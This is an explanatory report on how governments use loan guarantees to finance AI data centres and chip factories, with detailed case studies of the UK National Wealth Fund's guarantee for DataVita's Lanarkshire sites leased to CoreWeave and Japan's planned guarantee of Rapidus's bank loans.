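# Public credit guarantees as a tool for building sovereign AI compute

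## What a public credit guarantee is and why states use it for AI compute

A public credit guarantee is a promise by a public body to repay a lender part or all of a loan if the borrower fails to repay it. Governments have used guarantees for decades to steer bank lending towards small firms, exporters and home buyers. Some now use them, alongside cheap loans, purchase contracts and state investment, to get data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) built in their own countries.

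In the simplest case, a bank lends money to a company building a data centre, and the state promises to cover, say, 80% of the loan if the company cannot pay. That percentage is the guaranteed share. The loan depends most on the tenant or customer who will use the computers, because the borrower repays the bank out of the customer's payments. In the Scottish deal examined in the next section, the borrower is the developer DataVita, the main lenders are three commercial banks, the guarantor is the National Wealth Fund (a UK state investment body), and the tenant is the AI cloud company CoreWeave, according to the National Wealth Fund's *DataVita secures £300 million for data centre rollout* (2026).

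The guarantor normally charges a fee. In return, the lender carries less risk, so it can set aside less money against losses, ask for less collateral and offer the borrower better terms (Abraham and Schmukler, 2017, *Are Public Credit Guarantees Worth the Hype?*). The World Bank's *World Development Report 2022* compares a guarantee to an insurance product, and notes that after a default the lender usually still has to pursue the debt and share whatever it collects with the guarantor.

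Suppose a bank lends £100 million with a guaranteed share of 80%, the borrower defaults before repaying anything, and its assets sell for £40 million, leaving a loss of £60 million. If the guarantee splits each loss in proportion, the state bears £48 million and the bank £12 million. Some guarantees instead give first-loss cover, under which the state absorbs losses before the lenders bear any. With first-loss cover of up to £80 million, the state would bear the full £60 million. Two guarantees that each cover up to £80 million can therefore give a bank very different incentives to check its borrower. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking more risk, or checking less carefully, because someone else bears part of the loss. Abraham and Schmukler cite German research that linked public guarantees to greater risk-taking by banks, and they advise governments to leave lenders with enough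 risk that they keep checking borrowers carefully.

Additionality is investment that would not have happened without public support. In one Canadian programme, 67% of the guaranteed loans went to small firms that could not otherwise have borrowed. The other third presumably went to firms that would have found the money anyway.

Almost all of this evidence comes from schemes for small businesses, which exist in more than half of all countries, according to World Bank figures. These schemes spread risk across many borrowers. The median scheme in 2014 served about 1,400 firms, and its guarantees came to 0.11% of national income. A guarantee for a data centre puts a large sum behind one borrower, which may have only one customer. In *How to Strengthen the Management of Government Guarantees*, a guide for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Saxena (2017) warns that guarantees to a single beneficiary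 are more likely to involve higher costs, and that governments should compare them with direct support. The small-business record is therefore at best a rough guide to how guarantees for data centres would perform.

### Guarantees and the support that resembles them

Officials and journalists often use "guarantee" or "backstop" for different kinds of help. In its 2026 budget, the Canadian government promised domestic AI companies access to 500 megawatts of computing through "backstops and offtake agreements". An offtake agreement is a contract to buy what a project produces. According to BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026), the government seems likely to group small companies together and promise that someone will pay for the computing time they have committed to buy. That would protect the data centre's income, whereas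 a credit guarantee protects the bank that lends to it.

The table compares the credit guarantee with the four instruments that governments most often use instead of it or alongside it. A concessional loan has lower interest, a longer term or a later start to repayment than the market offers. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy a set amount of computing time in the future.

| Instrument | What the state pays, and when | Who bears the loss if the project fails |
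|---|---|---|
| Credit guarantee | Nothing at the start; it repays the lender if the borrower defaults | The state for the guaranteed share and the lender for the rest, after the owners have lost their own money |
| Grant | Cash to the builder, at the start or as construction proceeds | The state loses the grant; owners and lenders lose what they put in |
| Concessional loan | The whole loan at the start; repayments return over the years | The state, like any lender, for whatever the borrower cannot repay |
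| State equity | The price of the shares, at the start | The state and the other shareholders, before any lender loses; if the project succeeds, they share the profit |
| Purchase commitment | The price of computing time, as the facility delivers it | Owners and lenders if the facility never runs; the state if it must pay for time that nobody needs |

Deals often combine several of these. In the Scottish financing, the Scottish National Investment Bank, which the Scottish government owns, lent £35 million that the guarantee does not cover, while another public body insured the commercial banks.

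Companies can also act as guarantors. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026) reported that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, was negotiating US$250 billion (S$322 billion) of guarantees for a campus in Ohio that would cost more than US$500 billion. In August, Nvidia announced a smaller guarantee of US$105 billion. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that the cover starts only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, and that OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment on the site. Nvidia takes the risk in order to sell chips. States that take similar risks also have to decide what they want in return, and they are usually less clear about this than Nvidia was.

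### What the money buys

An AI data centre has four parts that matter to a lender: the building with its cooling, the power connection, the chips and the customer contract. They differ in cost, how long they last and what can go wrong.

Most of the money spent on an AI data centre goes on chips. An AI chip, or GPU, is a processor suited to training and running AI models. Fortune (2026) puts the price of one at $25,000 to $40,000, and a large site holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The industry measures these sites by the electricity they draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a typical nuclear power plant. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a gigawatt of server capacity costs about $44 billion, of which $30 billion goes on computing hardware. Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports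 that the chairman of Foxconn, which makes AI servers, gave a figure of up to $47 billion for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems. That includes about 3,557 racks of equipment at $9.1 million each, or about $32 billion, so hardware makes up a little over two thirds of the total in both estimates.

Other estimates range widely. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) compares the broker Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion with Nvidia's $50–60 billion. The estimates differ partly because they assume different generations of chips, and probably also because they serve different interests.

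The chips also become commercially obsolete before the rest of the site. Epoch AI models the yearly cost of owning and running a one-gigawatt site at about $8.5 billion. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. No other single assumption that Epoch AI reports changes the total as much. A bank that makes a long-term loan against chips therefore takes on the risk that better chips will appear sooner than expected, and a guarantor shares that risk.

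The power connection costs much less, but it determines when the income starts, and a loan guarantee does not shorten the wait for it. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) model the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. In their model, each year of delay in the United States costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the project's lifetime value, which is more than doubling the price of electricity would cost. They estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany.

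According to BetaKit, data-centre builders need very large purchase commitments before they can raise the money to start construction. A customer whose long contract makes this financing possible is called an anchor customer. Demand is now so strong that builders can choose among buyers, and small Canadian AI firms complain that larger customers crowd them out.

A chip factory, or fab, makes the processors that a data centre runs. Its owner installs hundreds of production tools in dust-free halls and has to make them work together, and it can take years before enough of the chips on each silicon wafer are good enough to sell. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said in 2024 that its first three factories in Arizona would cost more than $65 billion, or over $20 billion each. A modern factory therefore costs about half as much as a gigawatt of data centre.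 Like a data centre, a new chip factory can fail for lack of customers or electricity, but it can also fail because its production process does not work well enough.

### Three meanings of sovereign compute

Sovereign compute is AI computing capacity over which a state has some control. Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI, notes that governments are investing heavily in "AI sovereignty" even though the term is ambiguous. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three things a government might mean by it: that the data centres are on its territory, that a domestic company owns them, or that a domestic vendor supplies their chips. Domestic chips are out of reach for most countries, so the practical goal is a reliable supply of chips.

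A government can inspect and tax data centres on its territory, but they are spread unevenly across the world. Hawkins and colleagues surveyed nine leading cloud providers and found 132 clusters of data centres with AI chips in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa the only African one.

Ownership matters because some laws apply to a company wherever it operates. Tech Policy Press cites the US CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to disclose data they control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work at home and abroad. If sovereignty requires a domestic owner as well as a domestic site, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify in the Oxford survey, though it leaves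 out smaller local providers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operated 48% of them by value, but this figure is rough because no operator could be identified for about half of the projects.

Dependence on foreign suppliers is hardest to escape for chips. Most of the chips in the Oxford survey came from Nvidia, and the vast majority were made in Taiwan. Even a locally owned data centre on local land will fall behind if a foreign government blocks the next shipment, which is one reason some states also pay for chip factories. Brookings (2026) lists choke points from minerals and energy to talent, and recommends "managed interdependence", which means spreading risk across allies and suppliers.

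A state that guarantees a data-centre loan gets compute on its own territory almost by definition, but it gets domestic ownership only if it chooses a domestic borrower. The guarantee does not change where the chips come from.

### Why governments want it, and why they choose guarantees

Official announcements tend to give economic reasons first. The UK government presents its support in Lanarkshire as a way to create jobs and attract companies that might otherwise invest elsewhere. The National Wealth Fund adds that the project strengthens the country's "sovereign AI capability". Canada's stated aim is to give domestic firms access to computing they struggle to buy.

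Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that armed forces relying on foreign providers may lose access to compute in a crisis, and that other users may lose it too if an exporter imposes sanctions or sends its scarce capacity to other customers. They also expect host countries to have more say over AI rules, and to keep a tax base if automation moves income from wages to companies. They concede that foreign companies may still own and run the facilities, but think a company is easier to regulate once it has invested in the country.

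A finance ministry may prefer a guarantee to a grant because of how each affects the budget. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that subsidies have to be very large to change where companies build, because computing hardware dominates the budget and costs about the same everywhere. A grant of even 10% towards a $47 billion site would take $4.7 billion in cash. A guarantee on the same project takes no cash at signing and may bring in a little in fees. It does create a contingent liability, which the state must pay only if a specified event, such as a default, occurs. The IMF (2022) notes that cash-based budgets often leave out much of this liability.

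Economists measure the cost of a guarantee as the expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the loan that is not recovered and by the amount covered. Saxena notes that ministers may nonetheless see guarantees as "free of cost" and use them to avoid spending limits or to favour projects that would not survive ordinary parliamentary scrutiny.

Officials defend these guarantees by saying that lenders are holding back from sound projects. The National Wealth Fund's chief executive, Oliver Holbourn, says that private finance "can be difficult to secure for emerging infrastructure at this scale". Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the industry needs the help. They think a data centre that can get power will earn enough without public funds, and that governments should focus on permits and grid connections.

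Saxena's rule of thumb suggests where the two sides might agree. A guarantee makes sense when a project's benefits exceed its costs, the project is expected to earn a positive return, and the borrower is creditworthy, but the project cannot get financing without the state. The last two conditions rarely hold together, because creditworthy borrowers with profitable projects can usually get a bank loan. That leaves a fairly narrow class of projects, such as those of a size or type that local banks have not financed before, or those that sell to young domestic companies whose promises to pay do little to reassure lenders.

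## How a loan guarantee works: the Lanarkshire data centres

DataVita is a Scottish data-centre operator whose customers include central government, local authorities and universities. In August 2026 it raised about £300 million of debt to expand its DV1 data centre in North Lanarkshire and build another there, DV3. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips over the internet, has leased all the capacity of both for 15 years. Three commercial banks, ING, ABN AMRO and Santander, are lending £252.5 million, and the National Wealth Fund has guaranteed 80% of that, or £202 million. This is the first time the fund has supported computing capacity in the UK. The Scottish National Investment Bank is lending another £35 million and Siemens Financial Services roughly £12.5 million, and the guarantee covers neither loan.

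The public announcements do not give the fee, the interest rate or the length of the loan. However, the fund's published template contracts, which date from when it was called the UK Infrastructure Bank, show roughly how the guarantee operates. Hogan Lovells, the law firm that helped to design them, has also published a guide, *UK Infrastructure Bank's Guarantee to support UK infrastructure projects* (2023). The templates are for bonds and terms vary from deal to deal, so the DataVita contract may differ in places, but according to the guide the same structure also works for bank loans.

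### What the loan pays for

The loan almost certainly pays for buildings and their power and cooling equipment, and CoreWeave pays for the chips. The UK Government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* lists two uses for the money, expanding DV1 and building the second data centre. It does not mention buying chips, although it predicts that the site will be among the first AI Growth Zones (areas the government has chosen for data-centre building) to have advanced chips installed. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics had earlier reported that CoreWeave would deploy Nvidia chips at DataVita's site.

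That fits how CoreWeave normally pays for its equipment. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) covers seven of the company's loan agreements. CoreWeave sets up separate subsidiaries to hold individual customer deals. These borrow between 60% and 90% of the cost of the equipment, and the parent company has to find the rest. The customer's payments go into the deal's own account and repay the loan first.

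If hardware makes up its usual two thirds of the total cost, the chips in Lanarkshire could cost £600 million or more, and the National Wealth Fund guarantees none of that. This makes its guarantee safer than one on a loan secured against chips, since a building with a grid connection should keep its value for much longer. But CoreWeave has to borrow much more before it can use the buildings, and the fund has no control over whether it can.

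### From signing to recovery

The fund signs two main contracts, a guarantee to the lenders and an agreement that the borrower will reimburse the fund for any claims it pays. The template for the second is the UK Infrastructure Bank's *Guarantee and Reimbursement Agreement* (2024). The fund then notifies the Treasury, and a standing Treasury guarantee automatically covers the new one. If the fund fails to pay a valid claim within five business days, the lenders can go straight to the Treasury, which has two business days to pay. Lenders can therefore treat the fund's promise as almost equivalent to the UK government's own.

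The borrower pays a regular fee for the guarantee over the life of the loan. The National Wealth Fund's policy, set out in *Our products and terms*, is to price commercially, in line with other investors and according to the risk. Each percentage point of fee on £202 million would cost DataVita about £2 million a year. The template for the guarantee, the UK Infrastructure Bank's *Deed of Guarantee* (2024), does not allow the fund to cancel its cover for any reason, even if the borrower stops paying the fee.

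Banks normally pay out a construction loan in stages as the work proceeds, so the amount the fund has at risk rises during building and peaks when DataVita has drawn the whole loan. There is usually little or no rent during construction. DataVita's managing director said in August that work was well advanced and that the first facility would be finished in 2026. Once CoreWeave is paying rent, DataVita uses it to pay interest and repay the loan, and the amount at risk starts to fall.

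Suppose that CoreWeave stops paying in the sixth year, and DataVita then misses a payment of £10 million to the three banks. Santander, which acts as agent for the lenders, would probably send the fund a written demand, which is void if it does not follow a set form. The fund then has five business days to pay £8 million, leaving the banks £2 million short. The banks do not have to sue DataVita or sell any of its assets before they claim.

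The fund would owe only that £8 million at this point. A default normally allows lenders to demand the whole loan back at once (acceleration), but under the template guarantee the fund would still pay its share of each instalment on the original schedule, possibly for years. That would give the fund time to look for a new tenant, after which DataVita (or whoever had bought the buildings) might start paying again. The template also covers ordinary interest, but not penalty interest. If the DataVita contract has the same terms and no overall cap, an early default could eventually cost the fund more than £202 million before recoveries.

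As soon as the fund pays the lenders, DataVita owes it the same amount. A company that has just missed a loan payment is unlikely to have the money, so the fund's more useful right is subrogation. This lets the fund take over the lenders' claims for the amount it has paid, including their claims on DataVita's property. The fund can also charge DataVita for the legal costs of enforcement.

Hogan Lovells expects the fund to ask for the same security as the lenders it covers. In some deals the fund casts the votes attached to the debt it guarantees, so it helps decide whether to forgive a breach, change the terms of the loan or seize the assets. If the Lanarkshire contracts include this right, the fund probably has the largest single vote, because it covers about two thirds of the whole facility.

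The assets would be the two data centres and their power supply. A replacement tenant would also benefit from the site's status as a growth zone. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *Scotland's first AI growth zone*, the government has said that from April 2027 large data centres in Scottish zones could save up to £24 per megawatt-hour on electricity system costs. This makes the buildings easier to let again, which indirectly protects the guarantor.

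### How the fund and the banks share a loss

The Lanarkshire guarantee is very probably proportional, with the fund bearing 80p of each pound lost, although the announcement does not specify how the fund and the banks would divide a loss. It describes a "financial guarantee" equal to 80% of the three banks' lending. In the fund's list of products, a financial guarantee substitutes the state's credit for the borrower's on a particular debt, while first-loss guarantees cover a capped amount of the early losses on a portfolio of smaller debts. The European Investment Fund (EIF) also offers capped first-loss cover on portfolios.

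The difference would matter a lot to the banks. The table assumes that DataVita defaults when it owes them the full £252.5 million, and compares proportional cover of 80% with first-loss cover of up to £202 million.

| Share of the debt recovered | Total loss | Proportional: fund / banks | First-loss: fund / banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | £50.5m | £40.4m / £10.1m | £50.5m / £0 |
| 60% | £101m | £80.8m / £20.2m | £101m / £0 |
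| 20% | £202m | £161.6m / £40.4m | £202m / £0 |
| 0% | £252.5m | £202m / £50.5m | £202m / £50.5m |

Under first-loss cover, the banks lose money only if the assets raise less than a fifth of the debt, which is hard to imagine for a new building with a working grid connection. They would therefore bear hardly any of the risk, despite nominally keeping 20% of the loan. Under proportional cover, they lose money in every default where the debt is not fully recovered.

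The banks have up to £50.5 million of their own money at stake, which limits moral hazard by giving them a reason to read the lease carefully, check the building costs and monitor the tenant. The 80% guarantee seems to be a choice, since Hogan Lovells describes guarantees of up to 100%. The fund also guaranteed 80% of £500 million in lending by Lloyds to social housing providers, according to Mondaq's *Loans to social housing providers backed by National Wealth Fund guarantees*. The totals there imply a guarantee of about 70% on a parallel £500 million from Barclays.

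The public sector also carries more of the Lanarkshire debt than the 80% guarantee alone covers. Adding the Scottish National Investment Bank's £35 million to the £202 million guaranteed gives about £237 million, or 79% of the facility of about £300 million. Private lenders are exposed to only about £63 million. If every lender ranked equally and recovered 60% of its money, public bodies would lose about £95 million and private lenders about £25 million. However, the Scottish bank's £35 million is cash lent, while the fund's £202 million is only a contingent liability.

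### What the guarantee costs on average

Written as a formula for a single year:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan not recovered × amount covered

The fund has not published its estimates for DataVita, so the figures here are assumptions. If the chance of default is 2% a year and the lenders would lose 40% of what they are owed, the expected loss on the £202 million covered is 0.02 × 0.40 × £202 million, or about £1.6 million a year (0.8%). If they would lose 80%, perhaps because nobody else wants the buildings, the expected loss doubles to about £3.2 million a year (1.6%).

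The £1.6 million a year is an average. In most years the fund would lose nothing on this guarantee, but a default on the fully drawn loan would cost it about £81 million if 40% went unrecovered. A fund with hundreds of small guarantees could expect its actual losses to be fairly close to the average, but one with a few large guarantees could not. A 2% yearly chance of default comes to about 15% over eight years, the average length of the fund's investments, and about 26% over the 15 years of CoreWeave's lease. DataVita will be repaying the loan over this time, so a late default would cost less than an early one.

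The fund does have to record these costs before any default. In *The Path to Profitability*, its finance chief, Ropar (2025), explains that it books expected credit losses when it commits the money, even though it may never pay out any cash. Ropar also says the fund can take up to five times more risk per pound invested than commercial banks do. In the year to March 2025 it made a bigger loss than it had budgeted for, largely because of trouble in its digital infrastructure investments. These were in fibre broadband, which has different customers from an AI data centre, so they are weak evidence about Lanarkshire, but they do show that expected losses can be underestimated for a whole sector at once.

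### Why a guaranteed loan is cheaper for the bank

A bank has to charge enough interest to cover its own cost of borrowing, its running costs, the losses it expects and a return for its shareholders. A guarantee reduces the last two. Expected losses fall because the state bears most of them. Regulators also require banks to fund part of each risky loan with shareholders' money, known as capital, and they require less of it when a government guarantees the loan, so the bank needs to earn less for its shareholders.

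Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a bank must hold capital equal to 10% of an ordinary corporate loan but none against the guaranteed part, and that shareholders want 12% a year on that capital above the bank's normal cost of funding. The 2% default and 40% recovery figures come from the expected-loss example.

| Yearly cost of lending £252.5 million | No guarantee | 80% guaranteed |
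|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to the banks | £2.02m | £0.40m |
| Capital the banks must hold | £25.25m | £5.05m |
| Return on that capital | £3.03m | £0.61m |
| Expected loss plus return on capital | £5.05m | £1.01m |
| The same, as a share of the loan | 2.0% | 0.4% |

On these assumptions the banks could charge 1.6 percentage points less interest, which would save DataVita about £4 million a year. But DataVita also has to pay the fund's fee. If the fund charged only its expected loss of £1.6 million, DataVita would be about £2.4 million a year better off. If the fund charged what the banks would have charged for the same risk, 2% of £202 million, the fee would be about £4 million and the saving would disappear.

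A guarantee makes borrowing cheaper overall only if the state charges less than a bank would for bearing the risk. It might, because a government can borrow cheaply and spread a loss over all its taxpayers, though they still bear the loss. If the fund does charge about what other investors would, the main benefit to DataVita was probably the size of the loan or the banks' willingness to make it. Banks limit how much they lend to any one borrower or industry, and a guarantee frees up room under those limits. Ropar describes some of the fund's work as support for sound projects that have reached the limits of the market's capacity. Lanarkshire may or may not have been such a project.

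Private companies sell similar cover. According to Assured Guaranty's *Infrastructure FAQ* (2026), the insurer's guarantee may raise an infrastructure loan's rating from the BBB category, typical for such projects, to its own AA range, which also lets banks hold less capital against the loan.

The capital rules help explain why the template gives the state so few ways to avoid paying. According to Hogan Lovells, banks in the UK and the EU get capital relief only if the guarantee is legally enforceable, direct, unambiguous and quick to pay. If the fund could refuse a claim because DataVita had broken a promise to the government, the banks might have to hold more capital and would charge more interest.

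A state that wants something in return for its guarantee therefore has to get it from the borrower. It can do this through the reimbursement agreement, under which the fund need not issue the guarantee until it has received the documents and evidence it asked for, and the borrower agrees to meet a list of obligations. If the borrower later breaks them, the fund can pursue the borrower but must still pay the banks.

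### The tenant's credit

The loan depends on CoreWeave's rent, which comes from what AI companies pay CoreWeave for computing. If any of these payments stops, the fund may have to pay out on its guarantee. The fund does not guarantee revenue, so it does not have to pay the rent itself, but in practice most of its risk is that CoreWeave will stop paying.

CoreWeave's finances are mixed. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter 2026 revenue of $3.66 billion, up 168% on the year before, and $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue, but also a net loss of $709 million and about $46.9 billion of debt. CoreWeave's interest costs were $846 million, about four times its operating income. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the principal due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion during the quarter.

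Investors' opinion of this risk changed quickly around the time of the Lanarkshire deal. In June 2026 a US developer, Applied Digital, sold $1.59 billion of bonds at 7% interest to finance a data centre for CoreWeave. The rate had been 10% the previous November, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026). The fund announced its guarantee in August. In October CoreWeave's own bonds fell sharply, partly because a South Korean company in the same business had a poor stock-market debut. *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026) reported one large issue trading at about 79 cents on the dollar, with a yield of about 16%.

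These prices give a rough check on the assumed 2% chance of default. Burns's figures for an earlier CoreWeave loan imply that US government bonds were paying about 4% in the spring, so even before the October sell-off, investors in the Applied Digital bonds were getting about three percentage points extra for their risk. Three per cent of £202 million is about £6 million a year, nearly four times the £1.6 million of expected loss. The comparison is imperfect, because investors want to be paid for uncertainty as well as for expected losses, and Applied Digital's project is in another country. But of the available market prices, the one for these bonds is probably the closest to DataVita's situation, and it suggests that 0.8% would be a generously low price for the guarantee.

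CoreWeave's own bonds imply a much higher chance of default. They yielded 16%, which gave investors about 12 percentage points extra. If investors expected to lose 60% of their money in a default, that would correspond to a 20% chance of default each year. This overstates the real chance, again because the extra yield also includes a reward for uncertainty. Even a 10% annual chance would raise the fund's expected loss to about £8 million a year, assuming 40% of the money was not recovered.

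DataVita may be better placed than those bondholders, who have no claim on particular assets. A company in bankruptcy often keeps paying rent on sites that earn it money, and CoreWeave would have chips in the buildings and customers paying to use them. Lenders that are first in line for a particular customer's payments charge CoreWeave far less than its bondholders do. Dina reports that CoreWeave expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on a new loan of that type in November. Some analysts also think the bond market is too pessimistic. Goldman Sachs argued in October that investors were overestimating CoreWeave's future borrowing costs and underestimating the returns on its computing equipment.

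Much depends on contract terms that the companies have not published. It is unclear which CoreWeave company signed the lease, whether the parent would have to pay if a subsidiary could not, and whether CoreWeave could leave if the buildings were late. Large tenants sometimes pull out, as Microsoft did when it cancelled a UK data-centre deal in October 2026.

The fund is bound by the terms it agreed in August. A bondholder who became worried about CoreWeave in October could sell at a loss, but the fund cannot cancel its guarantee, and it cannot raise its price unless the fee letter allows it. A British public body has in effect insured three banks against the failure of an American company, which also decides who gets to use the computers.

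The cost of a failure would depend heavily on its cause. If CoreWeave failed because it had borrowed too much, while demand for computing stayed strong, another operator would probably take over the buildings within months and the fund might lose little. If it failed because demand had collapsed, other operators would be in trouble too and the buildings would be hard to let. The chance of default and the share not recovered would then rise together. With a 10% chance of default and 80% unrecovered, the expected loss is about £16 million a year, ten times the first estimate.

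## Guaranteeing loans for a chip factory: Rapidus in Japan

The Lanarkshire guarantee will help put computers in Britain, but their chips will come from abroad. Japan wants to make the chips at home as well. In 2022 eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, founded Rapidus, which is building a factory at Chitose on the northern island of Hokkaido. Rapidus aims to make chips of the 2-nanometre generation, the newest in volume production, which TSMC began making in late 2025. The government plans to guarantee most of about ¥2 trillion (roughly $13 billion) in bank loans to Rapidus, which would make its guarantee dozens of times larger than the Lanarkshire one.

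### Why a chip factory is harder to lend against

Before the banks lent to DataVita, CoreWeave had agreed to lease both data centres for 15 years. Rapidus has no such contract, and it cannot yet make the chips whose sales are supposed to repay its lenders.

In July 2025 Rapidus made working transistors of the type that 2-nanometre chips need, according to *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, an outline of the company's plan from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). But a processor also needs a lot of fast built-in memory, known as SRAM. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reports that combining the transistors into working memory cells is proving considerably harder.

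Even a process that works can lose money if its yield, the share of chips on each wafer good enough to sell, is too low. Suppose a wafer costs ¥3 million to process and holds 60 large chips. A 75% yield gives 45 good chips at about ¥67,000 each, while a 25% yield gives 15 at ¥200,000 each. TSMC's customers would have little reason to pay three times as much, and a lender cannot know in advance what yield Rapidus will reach.

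Customers also commit late. They first need the factory's process design kit, a package of rules and technical data describing what the factory can make. They then design the chip, order test versions and correct the faults before placing a large order. METI's advisers noted in their November 2025 report on the Rapidus plan that the company had not yet reached the stage where customers would commit. By April 2026 Rapidus was talking to more than 60 companies and had given rough quotes to about ten of them, according to METI's progress report *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026).

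In November 2026 Bloomberg and Jiji Press reported that Rapidus was behind on memory and yield. The ministry denied it, as FACTA's *ラピダス「27年度量産」絶望* (2026) recounts. Less than three weeks later, Nikkei reported that Rapidus would not mass-produce its high-performance AI chips until at least fiscal 2028 (April 2028 to March 2029). Design & Reuse's *Japan’s Rapidus delays full-scale AI chip production to 2028* attributes the delay to customers wanting more from AI chips, which has forced Rapidus to improve its designs. Standard chips for cars and robots are still due in the second half of fiscal 2027.

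METI planned the opposite order, with custom chips for AI data centres first and chips for cars and robots afterwards. The delay therefore affects the customers Rapidus expected to serve first. It also weakens the link to sovereign compute for a few years, since a factory making car chips doesn't add to a country's supply of AI chips. TSMC has been making 2-nanometre chips for Apple in steady volume since summer 2026, according to Ifeng's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026).

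The third difficulty for a lender is that Rapidus has to spend most of the money before it earns any. METI expects the 2-nanometre generation to cost more than ¥4 trillion, with about ¥2.6 trillion for research and development and about ¥1.6 trillion for investment in volume production. A bank can take machines as security, but it can't seize and sell research that has already been done.

### The financing plan

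Under METI's plan, Rapidus would start 2-nanometre production in the second half of fiscal 2027. Operating cash flow would turn positive around fiscal 2029, meaning that sales would cover the cost of running the factory from then on. Free cash flow, which also counts spending on new equipment, would turn positive around fiscal 2031, and Rapidus would list on the stock market at about the same time.

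Between 2029 and 2031 Rapidus would be earning money but spending more than it earned, mostly on later generations of chips, starting with 1.4 nanometres. METI expects these to need at least another ¥3 trillion. If any loan repayments fall due in those years, Rapidus would have to raise the money from new loans or new shareholders. The banks would then depend on someone agreeing to finance the next generation, even if the first one worked.

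Japan is funding Rapidus through research contracts, shares and loans. METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026) gives the yearly ceilings for the research contracts. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026) reports the government's latest plan to buy shares, which METI disclosed in October.

| Source of money | Planned amount | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State research contracts | About ¥2.65 trillion up to fiscal 2027 | ¥2.354 trillion approved |
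| State equity | ¥650 billion up to fiscal 2029 | ¥250 billion paid in |
| Private equity | About ¥1 trillion | About ¥175 billion paid in |
| Private loans, with state guarantees | More than ¥2 trillion | Still a target |
| Rapidus's own sales | No figure published | None expected from volume production before late 2027 |

The research contracts total almost exactly the ¥2.6 trillion that METI expects 2-nanometre research to cost, so the state is in effect paying for all of it. The first four rows total about ¥6.3 trillion, while the cost for all the generations is more than ¥7 trillion. The remaining ¥700 billion or more has to come from sales or from support the government has not yet agreed to. The state may also give Rapidus facilities and equipment in return for shares, but METI has not put a value on these.

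Rapidus (2026) and METI both reported that 32 companies invested ¥167.6 billion in fiscal 2025, exceeding METI's target of ¥130 billion. Rapidus still has to raise more than ¥800 billion. DIGITIMES's *Japan's major banks and corporations back Rapidus with massive financing* describes private investors as relatively cautious because of the amount of capital required and doubts about the technology and the customers.

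### The loans and the guarantee

In late 2025 Japan's three largest banks (MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho) gave Rapidus a letter of intent setting out the terms of loans of up to ¥2 trillion. Such a letter normally does not oblige a bank to lend. *3 Japan Megabanks Eye Loans of Up to 2 T. Yen*, a Jiji Press report carried by Adnkronos, says that the banks expected a guarantee from the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under METI.

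Chiang reports in *Japan poised to guarantee 80% of Rapidus chip loans* that the guarantee would cover up to 80% of the loans. That is the same share as in Lanarkshire, but here it would cover up to ¥1.6 trillion and leave the banks with ¥400 billion at risk. METI has not published a fee for the guarantee or said whether the IPA would share each loss proportionally with the banks.

A recent change in the law gave the IPA this power. According to METI's January 2025 outline of the change, the agency can buy shares in a chip maker, contribute facilities to it and guarantee its loans or bonds. It can also guarantee borrowing by companies that install high-performance servers, so Japan could use the same agency to support data centres.

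DIGITIMES reports that the banks would lend in stages from fiscal 2027, which starts in April 2027. Staging lets the guarantor see results before agreeing to the next stage. But much of the lending would have to come early, because Rapidus needs its production machines in place before it can sell many chips. The most useful information about yield will come only after those machines are running.

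There is no sign that the banks have lent anything yet. METI's June 2026 funding table, in a briefing to its subcommittee on next-generation chips, still listed the guaranteed loans as funding it aimed to secure. In October Rapidus still planned to borrow about ¥2 trillion but needed more equity first, according to 권 (2026), *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토*.

That is why METI wants to invest another ¥400 billion. Lenders look at a company's equity ratio, the share of its assets paid for by its owners, because the owners lose their money first. With the ¥425 billion paid in so far and ¥2 trillion of loans, the ratio would be about 18%. The extra state money would raise it to about 29%.

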